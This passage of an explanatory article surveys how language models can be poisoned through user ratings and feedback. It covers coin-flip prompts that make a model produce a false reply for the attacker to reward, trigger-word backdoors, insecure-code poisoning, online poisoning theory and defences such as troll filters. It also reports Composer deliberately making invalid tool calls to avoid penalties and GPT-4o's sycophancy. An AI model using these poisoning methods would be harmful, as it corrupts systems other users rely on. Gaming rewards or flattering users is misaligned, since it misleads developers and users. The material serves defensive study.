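The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The positive number β controls how quickly the loss levels off. The term z₀ measures how far the model has drifted overall from the reference, so the loss improves only when a praised reply gains more than that drift.

Suppose a user gives a reply a thumbs up. When training starts, h and z₀ are both zero, so the loss is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of that reply and changes nothing else, h becomes log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.48. If the user had given a thumbs down, the same change would have raised the loss to about 0.52.

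For DPO, each example has a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋:

ℓ_DPO = −log σ(β · [h(U, y₊) − h(U, y₋)])

The loss depends only on how probable the preferred reply is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall because the preferred reply has become more probable or merely because the rejected one has become less probable.

### Two earlier attacks through feedback

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied a dishonest annotator in the classic RLHF method. The annotator writes harmful requests that end in a secret trigger word and labels the more harmful of two replies as the better one. The annotator is trying to plant a back door, so that the finished model behaves safely until somebody adds the trigger word to a request. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public set of comparisons from Anthropic and training Llama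 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons, 212 in all, the smaller reward model's accuracy at telling safe replies from harmful ones fell from 73% to 43% if the trigger was present. Planting the back door in the language model itself required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, ten times as many, which they thought might be impractical for a real attacker. Poisoning 3% was enough if they ran the reinforcement learning for two passes, or if the attacker poisoned only requests about one topic.

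Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, studied coding tools that learn from how programmers correct their suggestions. The attacker has more control here because the attacker writes the text of each correction. The researchers built a local code-completion system around a model with 350 million parameters and trained it on five successive batches of simulated feedback. Each poisoned example paired a trigger in the unfinished code with the attacker's text in the completion. The triggers were things programmers ordinarily write, such as a comment about setting up a secure connection, so victims would supply them without knowing.

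Nine poisoned examples among the 85,082 in the last batch were enough to affect the model. When the trigger was present, the model suggested an outdated security protocol in 68.6% of tests, suggested a software package with a deceptively misspelled name in 28.7%, and advertised a rival plotting library in 20.5%.

When Sun and colleagues put the same small share of poison in the first batch only, all three success rates fell to zero after four batches of clean training. With 1% poison in the first batch, between 31% and 96% of the attacks still worked after four clean batches. Poisoning the last batch as well restored the effect even at the lowest dose. Sun and colleagues estimate that about ten accounts could maintain such an attack on a service where 100,000 users share their data, assuming each account gives as much feedback as an ordinary one.

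In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues rebuilt a coding assistant that saves users' corrected code in memory and shows it to GPT-3.5 as examples for similar requests. The system saved 88 of 94 malicious corrections, but they produced the attacker's result for only 0.6% to 8.8% of other users' requests.

### Making the model write the falsehood

A chat user who can only rate replies cannot write the reply that enters the training data, and if she asks a question directly, the model will seldom give the false answer she wants to reward. Hilel and colleagues solved this problem with a prompt that contains both a true reply and a false one and tells the model to choose between them by flipping a coin. The attacker gives a thumbs up when the false reply appears. In the attack on code, she also gives a thumbs down when the secure version appears.

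The main test used an invented animal called a wag. The false reply described it as an animal from the African jungle, while the true one said that no such species was known. Victims would ask only "What is a Wag?", so the attack depends on a preference learned during coin flips carrying over to a prompt without one. A second version of the prompt put this question after the coin flip, making it more like the victims' prompt.

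The models followed the instruction well enough. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen gave the attacker's reply 46.67% of the time. Zephyr-7B-beta, the model in the main experiments, included it in 68% of its replies, sometimes with extra text around it.

### Why an even chance teaches the most

A toy model, much simpler than KTO, shows the reason for the coin. Suppose the language model has a single adjustable number s, and gives the false reply with probability p = σ(s). The attacker rates only the false reply, always with a thumbs up. With the basic loss for ratings, −r · log π, one such rating pushes s upwards by an amount proportional to

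d(log p)/ds = 1 − p

This push is large when the false reply was improbable and close to zero when it was almost certain anyway. But the attacker can reward the false reply only when it appears, which happens in a share p of her attempts. The expected push per attempt is therefore

p · (1 − p)

The value of p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.01, because there is almost never anything to reward, and an attacker would need about 25 times as many attempts for the same push. It is also about 0.01 at p = 0.99, because the model has almost nothing left to learn. Zephyr's 68% gives 0.22, which is close to the maximum, so the odds need not be exactly even.

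If the user also gives each true reply a thumbs down, the expected push doubles but is still highest at the same value of p. If the model writes two independent replies to the coin-flip prompt, the chance that one is true and the other false follows the same expression, 2p(1 − p), and is also highest at p = 1/2.

The toy model assumes that the attacker can make only a limited number of attempts. If she could repeat the prompt without limit, the push per rated example, 1 − p, would matter more, and rating a rare false reply would change the model more than rating a common one. Hilel and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned examples in each experiment rather than the number of attempts, so their results do not measure how much the even odds help.

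The toy model also does not explain why the effect of training should carry over to the plain question. In the training examples that Hilel and colleagues print, heads always leads to the false reply. A model could lower its loss on these examples by favouring heads, without changing its answers about wags elsewhere.

The same reasoning may partly explain why Rando and Tramèr needed so much more poisoned data to corrupt the language model than the reward model. During reinforcement learning, a language model receives the corrupted reward only if it writes a harmful reply itself. If it seldom does, it has few chances to learn from that reward.

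KTO has some protection against bad ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example has almost no influence once its h is very far above or below z₀. They suggest that this helps the method ignore mislabelled replies, which can be hard to fit. At the start of training, however, h is zero for every reply, so this weighting gives the attacker's ratings as much influence as anyone else's.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

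In the standard experiment, Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public set of ratings that stood in for honest users' feedback. They then tested the model on questions with a true and a false option and counted how often it gave the false option the higher probability.

| False content | Before training | After training |
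|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, coin flip only | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animal, coin flip and question | 5% | 65% |
| Invented animal, attacker writes the replies | 5% | 97% |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | 0–3% | 53% |

In the third row, included for comparison, the attacker could put any text into the training data. Without that ability, the attacker did 32 percentage points worse with the better of the two prompts.

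A model choosing at random between two options would pick the false one about 50% of the time. The plain coin flip brought Zephyr to 51%, so it removed the model's preference for the truth but gave it little preference for the falsehood. The 65% for the invented animal and the 80.7% for financial news show a real preference for the false option.

The false news included a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 share index and the cancellation of an iPhone. Zephyr accepted such claims 34% of the time even without poison, which Hilel and colleagues attribute to small models' tendency to make things up. They call their result conservative because the attack had to overcome this noisy starting point. But a model with only a weak tendency to reject false claims could equally have been easier to poison.

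Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. A developer who evaluated a new checkpoint only with such tests would have no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the ratings.

In these experiments, a script, not a person, paired each prompt with a reply and assigned the label. This shortcut is reasonable because the models produce the required replies about half the time, but real ratings would be messier, since some of Zephyr's real replies, for example, would have contained the extra text.

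### Choosing a false answer and volunteering one

People usually ask a chatbot a question, such as what a wag is, or request a piece of code. They rarely give it two statements to choose from, so Hilel and colleagues repeated the tests with open questions and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers contained the attacker's claims or showed their influence.

The attack on code still worked. With the standard 2,000 examples, 60% of the model's solutions turned off the check that a website's security certificate is genuine. Without that check, someone who intercepts the connection can read or alter the data. The training and the test both involved requests to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, where an intercepted connection could cost a lot of money.

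Attempts to plant the invented animal and the false news were much less successful. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% poison, the model reverted to the answers it would have given anyway. False content appeared only in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, where it showed up in 16% of answers. Half of those examples were poisoned, a larger share of ratings than any single user of a large service could supply.

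Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model between two things it already does than to teach it something new. Turning off the certificate check is a common shortcut in published code, so the model could probably already produce it and only had to do so more often. The wag was new to the model, and so were the events in the false headlines, although the headlines concerned familiar companies and institutions. If this explanation is right, ratings are a poor way to spread an invented fact but work better for making a model's existing bad behavior more common.

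The amount of poison the code attack needs is less clear. The later version of the study reports the multiple-choice result of 53% for 2,000 examples with 10% poison, or 200 poisoned examples. The text of the original version reports the same result for 5,000 examples with 40% poison, or 2,000 poisoned examples.

### How far honest ratings dilute the poison

The attack looks most practical in the multiple-choice test on financial news. Hilel and colleagues trained 240 models for each combination of 0 to 1,000 poisoned examples and 0 to 10,000 clean ones. One person could easily produce 100 ratings, and according to the later version of the paper, that many poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still led models to select the false option 73% of the time, against a baseline of 34%.

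But the original version reports 73% for 1,000 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. The two versions probably describe the same experiment, in which case one of them gives the wrong ratio of poisoned to clean examples. Until someone repeats the test, it is safer to treat 73% as the result for one poisoned example per ten clean ones than for one per hundred.

Hilel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the total. They reason that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while honest ratings on other subjects neither strengthen nor cancel that push. But their results show that clean data does dilute the poison somewhat. With 2,000 clean examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the rate from 26.75% to 85%, a gain of about 58 percentage points. With 10,000 clean examples, the same poison raised it from 32%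 to 73%, a gain of 41 points, so five times as much clean data reduced the effect by almost a third.

Real users' ratings might dilute the poison more than the UltraFeedback ratings did in this experiment. Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback, so the researchers expected it to change the model very little, and they chose it partly for that reason. On a real service, other people would also ask about the S&P 500 and reward true answers, which would counteract the attacker's ratings.

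Nobody would oppose the attacker's ratings on a subject that nobody else asks about. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that when people disagree about two replies to the same prompt, KTO moves the model towards the one most of them prefer, provided that good and bad ratings have equal weight. The attacker would be the majority on the subject of wags because no one else would be rating replies about them.

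### Weaker effects with pairs of replies

Hilel and colleagues also repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, keeping the prompts and the 10% share of poison. They report a rate of 11% on multiple-choice questions but do not make clear whether this is the final rate or the rise above the untrained model's rate. False content appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. They describe these effects as comparable to those under KTO, but KTO's multiple-choice rates were 51% and 65%. The DPO result shows that the attack does not depend entirely on KTO and suggests that the choice of training method matters a great deal.

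A newer experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Researchers used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs to make a Pythia model and a Qwen model express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The attack worked in 30% of cases on the Pythia model and 7% on the Qwen model. Both had learned to prefer the attacker's reply in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but this preference only partly affected what they wrote in reply to new prompts.

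One explanation the paper offers is that DPO rewards the gap in probability between two replies rather than the probability of the preferred one. A model can widen that gap by making the rejected reply less probable, and then give a third reply when a user asks an open question. The attacker in this paper could use ready-made pairs without having to get the model to produce the text, so an attacker who could only rate replies would probably do worse.

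### What would be different in a commercial system

Hilel and colleagues contacted major providers about the attack but tested it only on models they could train themselves. In their experiments, every rating was used directly in the training loss. Meta puts several steps between a user's rating and the loss, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026).

Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger partly on users' conversations. Before training, it removes prompts that are very similar to one another, which would probably catch many of an attacker's repeated coin flips. A separate model learns to predict which replies will get a thumbs up. Meta uses these predictions only as an extra score when it ranks several new replies to choose the best for training. It does not use them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because users' ratings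 turned out to be misleading. For example, people often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, so the predictor learned to favour flattering goodbyes.

To influence such a system, an attacker would first have to use ratings to train the predictor to favour the false reply. That reply would then have to appear among the new candidates and beat the others on a score that depends mainly on trained annotators' judgements.

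Meta's choice of prompts for reinforcement learning might also help the attacker. Nie and colleagues prefer prompts whose candidate replies receive widely different scores, because the model can learn the most from them. A coin-flip prompt that survived the earlier filters could qualify, because it produces two very different replies. The annotators' preferences would then largely decide which one the model learned to give. Meta asked them to rank replies by how engaging they were, and a reply about a jungle animal that dances in the rain may well be more engaging than one saying that no such animal exists.

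## Models retrained on live use, and how much poisoned data moves them

Hilel and colleagues trained each of their models once, on a fixed set of ratings. A product that retrains continually gives an attacker more chances, because the attacker can give feedback on each new checkpoint and see what the last attempt achieved. The coding company Cursor has described such a product in unusual detail. The failures Cursor reported came from badly designed rewards, and the failures of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 came partly from sincere ratings. Estimates of how much poisoned data an attacker would need come from simpler models or from other kinds of training.

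### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's own model for its AI code editor, edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. It learns mainly in simulated coding sessions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes this process for one version. The training system picks a programming problem, has the model attempt it several times, scores the solutions on qualities such as correctness and concision, and updates all the weights based on those scores. Users' reactions don't affect the scores.

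In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues explained why Cursor had added training on live use. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer well but the programmer badly. Each round of live training has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of interaction.
2. Cursor's software turns those responses into rewards.
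3. The training program works out a change to all the weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests to make sure that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next round collects data from it.

A round of retraining takes about five hours, which is short enough that the rewards are based on what the current model did. Data from an older checkpoint would make training more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps. Even fresh data is noisy, so each round needs a large batch, which also limits any one user's influence.

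Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving versions with and without live training to different users and comparing the results. With live training, Composer's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the underlying rates or the number of users. The gains are modest, but a company that can repeat the process several times a day may not need large gains each time.

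SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Cursor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). The description of the loop predates both events and may not match how Grok Build works now.

### Two rewards that went wrong

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and sometimes calls them incorrectly. Cursor originally left every example with an invalid call out of training, so Composer was not penalised for failing a task if it had made an invalid call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

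The second problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the code it changed, so a bad edit could lower its reward but a question could not. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer an incentive to stop asking them. Cursor's staff noticed in their monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and they changed the reward. Without that change, the share would have collapsed.

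Nobody attacked Composer in either case, but both failures show how much depends on the rules that turn behaviour into reward. Cursor wanted to reward useful work, but its software could observe only signs of it, such as a valid call or an edit that stayed in place. The model exploited that difference, and a hostile user could do the same by keeping an insecure edit, undoing a secure one, or complaining about a good answer.

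Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it harder for a model to get away with cheating, because real users object when it fails to do its job, so each attempt works like a bug report. This argument is reasonable when the model is cheating its users, but much weaker when a user is poisoning the model, since she will not object to the behaviour she is trying to teach. Other programmers who later receive the insecure code might object, but only if they notice that it is insecure.

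The monitoring has a similar limit. A collapse in edits across the whole product is easy to see, but a change that affects one rarely used software package would hardly alter the overall figures. Cursor's tests would probably miss such a change too. They include CursorBench, whose tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, so a package those engineers never use would not appear in that benchmark.

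### How a false signal could pay off

Cursor had first used live training on Tab, a model that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. In a post that Cursor published on 12 September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with simple numbers. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

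0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 0.25. The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of possible jumps to other places in the code. The version of Tab trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted 28% more of those it made.

The formula gives a rough idea of what an attacker would have to do. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain bad suggestion only 10% of the time, and the attacker's accounts always accept it. If those accounts receive a share a of all its appearances, the overall acceptance rate is

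0.1(1 − a) + a = 0.1 + 0.9a

This passes 25% when a is greater than one sixth. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so no small group could supply a sixth of the responses to a common suggestion. For a suggestion that appears only beside an obscure package, a few accounts might be enough. The attacker would still have to make Tab show the suggestion, and the model would have to learn about that package separately from the rest of its work.

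Cursor's plans could make poisoning easier. Jackson and colleagues want to tailor Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work, so it would learn from smaller groups in which each user has more influence. They also expect agents to work for hours before a user responds. Each response would then be a clearer judgement of a finished task, but there would be fewer responses, so a false one would be harder for honest ones to outweigh.

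### Sincere ratings and the GPT-4o update

Cursor's approach was uncommon in 2025. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months. Less frequent updates can also cause problems. In about a year, OpenAI had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The April 2025 update, which added users' thumbs up and thumbs down as a reward, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

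OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial separately. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings were one likely cause among several, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates their effects.

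OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the evaluations and the A/B test. The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it partly measured how much people liked the answers, which training had increased. Cursor's A/B test shares this weakness to some degree, since it partly measures whether users accept edits.

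The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when the measurements look good.

The users who rated GPT-4o were not trying to change it, but most of them mildly preferred responses that agreed with them. Averaging ratings over many people does not remove a preference that most of them share. An attacker has to use several accounts or a group of helpers to produce ratings that lean the same way.

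### Shifting a running average

The simplest model of continual learning has one number, θ, which follows a stream of data x:

θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηx

Each update moves θ a small fraction η of the way towards the newest value. Suppose honest data averages 0 and an attacker supplies 5% of the values, all equal to 10. The average of everything that arrives is

0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · 10 = 0.5

and θ settles around 0.5. The learning rate η has no effect on this long-run shift. It determines how quickly the shift appears and how quickly it goes away.

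If the attacker stops, each clean update multiplies the remaining shift by 1 − η on average. After t clean updates it is

0.5 · (1 − η)ᵗ

With η = 0.01, half the shift is gone after about 69 updates, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. With η = 0.001, this takes about 693 updates. A smaller η slows both poisoning and recovery.

In this model, the damage depends on the share of poisoned data and on how extreme the values can be. Doubling the honest data roughly halves the shift, and honest data removes the remaining shift once the attack ends. Both reassuring results depend on every example affecting the same number, whatever the example is about.

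### Why a large model may not forget

In a language model, a rating for a lentil recipe need not affect what the model says about an invented animal. Let g(θ) be the log-probability of the attacker's reply to a certain question. If the developer takes one training step on a clean example with loss ℓ, the change in g is approximately

g(θ') − g(θ) ≈ −η · ∇g(θ) · ∇ℓ(θ)

The product of the two gradients measures how much a training step on the clean example also changes the probability of the attacker's false reply. If the clean example gives the true answer to the same question, the step makes the false reply less likely. If the example is about something else, the product may be close to zero, and the step then barely changes that probability.

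The running average can reproduce this if it has a separate number for each subject. Suppose only one honest example in 1,000 concerns the attacker's subject. It still takes 69 clean updates to halve the shift in that subject's number, but those updates now require 69,000 honest examples.

An attacker also needs less poison when there are few honest examples on the same subject. Suppose the attacker's examples make up 0.1% of all data, and honest examples on that subject make up another 0.1%. Half the data on the subject is then poison, so the number for that subject settles around 5. This is ten times the earlier shift, with a fiftieth of the poison. If nobody else mentions the subject, there is no honest data to offset the attacker's examples.

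Real models lie between these two extremes. They use the same weights for different subjects, so training on one subject can disturb another, and planted associations sometimes fade. In Sun and colleagues' code-completion experiment, the effect of a very small dose of poison disappeared after four batches of clean training, but much of the effect of a 1% dose remained. Under the one-number model, both effects would fade by the same proportion.

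### When the attacker strikes

A system that learns from a stream is sensitive to the order of its data. In the running average, an example that arrived k updates before the end has a weight of

η(1 − η)ᵏ

in the final value. With η = 0.01, the last example therefore counts twice as much as one that came 69 updates earlier. An attacker who cares only about the final model should strike late. One who wants to do harm throughout should start early, so that the poison affects more of the versions that people use.

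Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, define these two aims formally. They study a linear classifier, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes using one weight for each feature. It has weights wₜ after t updates, and f(wₜ) measures how well those weights serve the attacker. In the semi-online setting, the developer uses only the model at the end of a stream of T examples, so the attacker maximises f(w_T). In the fully-online setting, people use every version along the way, and the attacker maximises

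f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T)

Training on a stream of ratings and then releasing one model is close to the semi-online setting. Cursor's loop is closer to the fully-online setting, because programmers used each checkpoint while Cursor prepared the next.

Wang and Chaudhuri assume an attacker who sees the entire stream in advance, including its order, and knows the learning method and any defences. The attacker can alter up to K examples, but each must stay within fixed bounds, which rules out absurdly large values. In the experiments, the attacker tried to make the classifier wrong as often as possible on streams of 400 examples from four sources, including handwritten digits and spam e-mails.

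Attacks designed for a data stream did better than attacks that ignored the order of the data or simply swapped labels. When the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly, the best attacks on the final model mostly changed examples near the end of the stream. When it fell fast, they changed examples near the start, because later updates were too small to correct the damage. In the fully online setting, the most effective method overall was to teach the model something wrong early and then repeat it at intervals.

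The final model was easier to attack than the whole series of models. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that the final model depends heavily on fewer examples, and they recommend methods that average over many versions so that no small group of examples has too much influence. This gives some support to frequent updates with large batches. But a real user cannot see everyone else's future data, and usually adds examples instead of altering honest ones. An attack on one narrow behaviour may also need far less poisoned data than one on a classifier's overall accuracy.

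### What can be guaranteed against an adaptive attacker

Someone attacking a live product can watch each new version and adjust the next batch of poisoned data. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) prove upper limits, which they call certificates, on the harm such an attacker can do. A certificate covers every possible strategy, as long as its assumptions hold.

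Their attacker can observe everything the learner has done so far. Each new example is poisoned with a fixed probability ε, as if a constant share of users were hostile, and poisoned values have to stay within a known range. Bose and colleagues measure the harm ℓ_adv as a long-run average. For any function λ of the weights that the analyst cares to choose, this average is at most the largest possible value of

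E[λ(θ')] + ℓ_adv(θ) − λ(θ)

where θ is any current state of the learner, θ' is its state after the next update, E is the average over the random choice of clean or poisoned data, and the attacker picks the worst permitted poison. In the long run, the average of λ after an update equals its average before, so the two λ terms cancel and only the harm remains. Every choice of λ gives a valid limit, and the analyst looks for the lowest.

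Bose and colleagues' first example is the running average above, with random noise added as a defence. Suppose there is no noise, η = 0.01, 5% of the data is poisoned, values must lie between −10 and 10, and honest data is always 0. If the harm is θ² and λ is a multiple of θ², the lowest upper limit on the harm is about 0.30. An attacker who sends 10 every time achieves about 0.27, so one who watches every update could do only slightly better.

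A learner can lower the limit by pulling θ back towards zero at each step. In the running average, a pull of strength σ reduces the long-run shift from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 + σ). The pull also reduces the effect of honest data by the same factor.

Bose and colleagues derived certificates for running averages and linear classifiers. They tested the certificates on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and on a simple reward model that predicts how helpful people will find a reply. In the image tests, the attacks they tried always did less damage than the certified limit. The reward model is the closest of these to the systems companies use, but it only fits a linear score to the output of a fixed language model. They leave deep networks that learn from human feedback to future work, so no such guarantee covers a model like Composer.

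The assumption that poison makes up a constant share of the data is also doubtful for live products. An attacker can create many accounts one week and none the next, and can concentrate on one subject, where the share of poison may be far higher than in the data as a whole.

### A near-constant number of documents

The best evidence on how much poisoned data an attacker needs to affect a large language model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies two kinds of training that don't involve live feedback: pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge collection of text, and fine-tuning, in which it learns from a smaller set of example replies.

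The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. This text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. The documents were meant to create a back door that made the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The researchers trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

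One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. If the attack's strength depended mainly on the share of poisoned text, as it does with the one-number running average, it should have been much weaker against the largest model.

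A likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so the model can't learn from clean documents to ignore it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean data.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

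In a third set of experiments, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The attack became less reliable after at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text. How fast it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples were spread through the training data, but Souly and colleagues draw no general rule from only three cases. They also did not test whether a back door from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

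Anthropic, whose researchers took part, cautions that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It adds that attackers have been limited more by whether they can get their text into the training data than by how many documents they can write.

Live feedback differs from both settings. Souly's attacker writes the whole training example, including the reply, and chooses a trigger that nobody else uses. A user of a chatbot or coding tool mostly reacts to what the model has written. The developer then turns those reactions into rewards, trains on them in large batches and tests the result before releasing it. Hilel and colleagues studied ratings and found that clean data diluted the poison, but by much less than its quantity would suggest. The figure of 250 is therefore not an estimate of how many false ratings it would take to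 change Composer or ChatGPT. But it does make it unsafe to assume that a product is protected because its honest users vastly outnumber its attackers, especially on subjects those users never raise.

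## Screening what a system is allowed to learn

Having many honest users does not reliably protect a system from poisoning, so developers also try to block it directly. They can discard suspicious ratings before training, test a new checkpoint before releasing it, or stop an assistant from saving or recalling false entries in its memory. In experiments, some of these screens cut attack success rates to almost zero. They often work less well when the attacker knows about them, and not every study has tested that case.

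### Judging users by their whole record

Meta faced this problem in 2022, when it put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States and planned to train later versions on the conversations. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that Meta would train on the data in successive large batches, not while people were talking to the chatbot. This left time to filter the data.

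In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to separate "helpers", who give honest feedback, from "trolls", who do not. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, simulated users, half of them trolls, label messages as safe or unsafe, and a small classifier learns from the labels. Each user supplies about ten messages, and the training set has only 200.

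A message-by-message filter splits the training data into several parts. For each part, it trains a model on the other parts, compares the model's predictions with the users' labels for that part, and removes every label that disagrees. A user-level filter counts each user's disagreements and drops all data from users who have too many. The most successful method combined the two, dropping the worst users and then removing individual suspicious labels from the rest.

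The table shows how often the classifier was wrong on clean test messages after training. For the last column, the researchers removed all the troll data, which they could do because they knew who the trolls were.

| Type of troll | What the troll does | No filter | Message by message | Combined filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Gives the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
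| Master | Does the same with messages that are hard to classify | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe | Labels everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Labels everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy | Often labels at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight | Sends only hard, unsafe messages and labels them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

When there were no trolls, the combined filter raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%. Dropping whole users without checking individual labels was less effective, with an error rate of 23% for standard trolls, because even those trolls supply some correct labels.

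No filter helped against gaslight trolls, and all but one made the classifier worse. These trolls might send insults that contain no swear words. Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters failed partly because nobody in the training data labels such messages correctly, so the filters have no good examples to learn from.

The researchers also tested their approach on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Taking a user's other messages into account again worked better than judging each message separately. But these users had not labelled anything, so the test measured how well the filter found rude or useless messages, not false ratings.

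### Why a longer record helps

Suppose a detector is right 70% of the time about whether a message comes from a troll, and its errors are independent. If it judges 20 messages from one account and goes with the majority, the chance that it is right about the account is

Σₖ₌₁₁²⁰ C(20, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.95

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of 20, and a tie counts as a failure. For an account with only one message, the chance is still 70%. An attacker who spreads 20 messages over 20 accounts therefore takes away the whole benefit.

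The errors may also not be independent. If an attacker's style causes the detector to classify each of their messages correctly only 40% of the time, a majority vote over 20 messages is correct only about 13% of the time. More messages then make the detector more likely to be wrong about that user. This may be what happened with the gaslight trolls, since dropping whole users raised the error rate from 21% to 38%, the highest in the benchmark.

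An attacker can also be honest most of the time. The standard trolls in SafetyMix lie in 80% of their labels, but someone who only wants to promote one insecure software package could give 95 honest ratings and five false ones. That account would have an excellent record, so the developer would have to catch the five false ratings individually, which works only if the filter's model can already identify the package as insecure.

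### Limits on each account and tests before release

A cap on ratings per account limits the damage from an attacker the filter misses. Suppose 100,000 users give ten ratings each and one attacker gives 5,000, or about 0.5% of the total. If training uses at most 20 ratings from any account, the attacker's share falls to 0.002%. The attacker would need 250 accounts to get back to 0.5%.

A cap does not stop attackers who give no more feedback than ordinary users, like the ten accounts in Sun and colleagues' estimate. On a subject that nobody else rates, 20 ratings may also be the only ones. A developer could ignore feedback on a subject until enough long-standing accounts have given some, but the model would then learn nothing from rare, honest requests.

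The last chance to stop poisoned weights is to test the new checkpoint before release, as Cursor does in every round. General tests are not enough, as experiments by Hilel and colleagues showed. A more promising test would run the questions from the latest ratings on both the old and new checkpoints and have people check the answers that changed most. This could reveal, for example, that the new checkpoint treats an invented animal as real. But many answers also change for good reasons, so the reviewers would have to distinguish those changes from the effects of poisoning.

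### Telling the model what not to save

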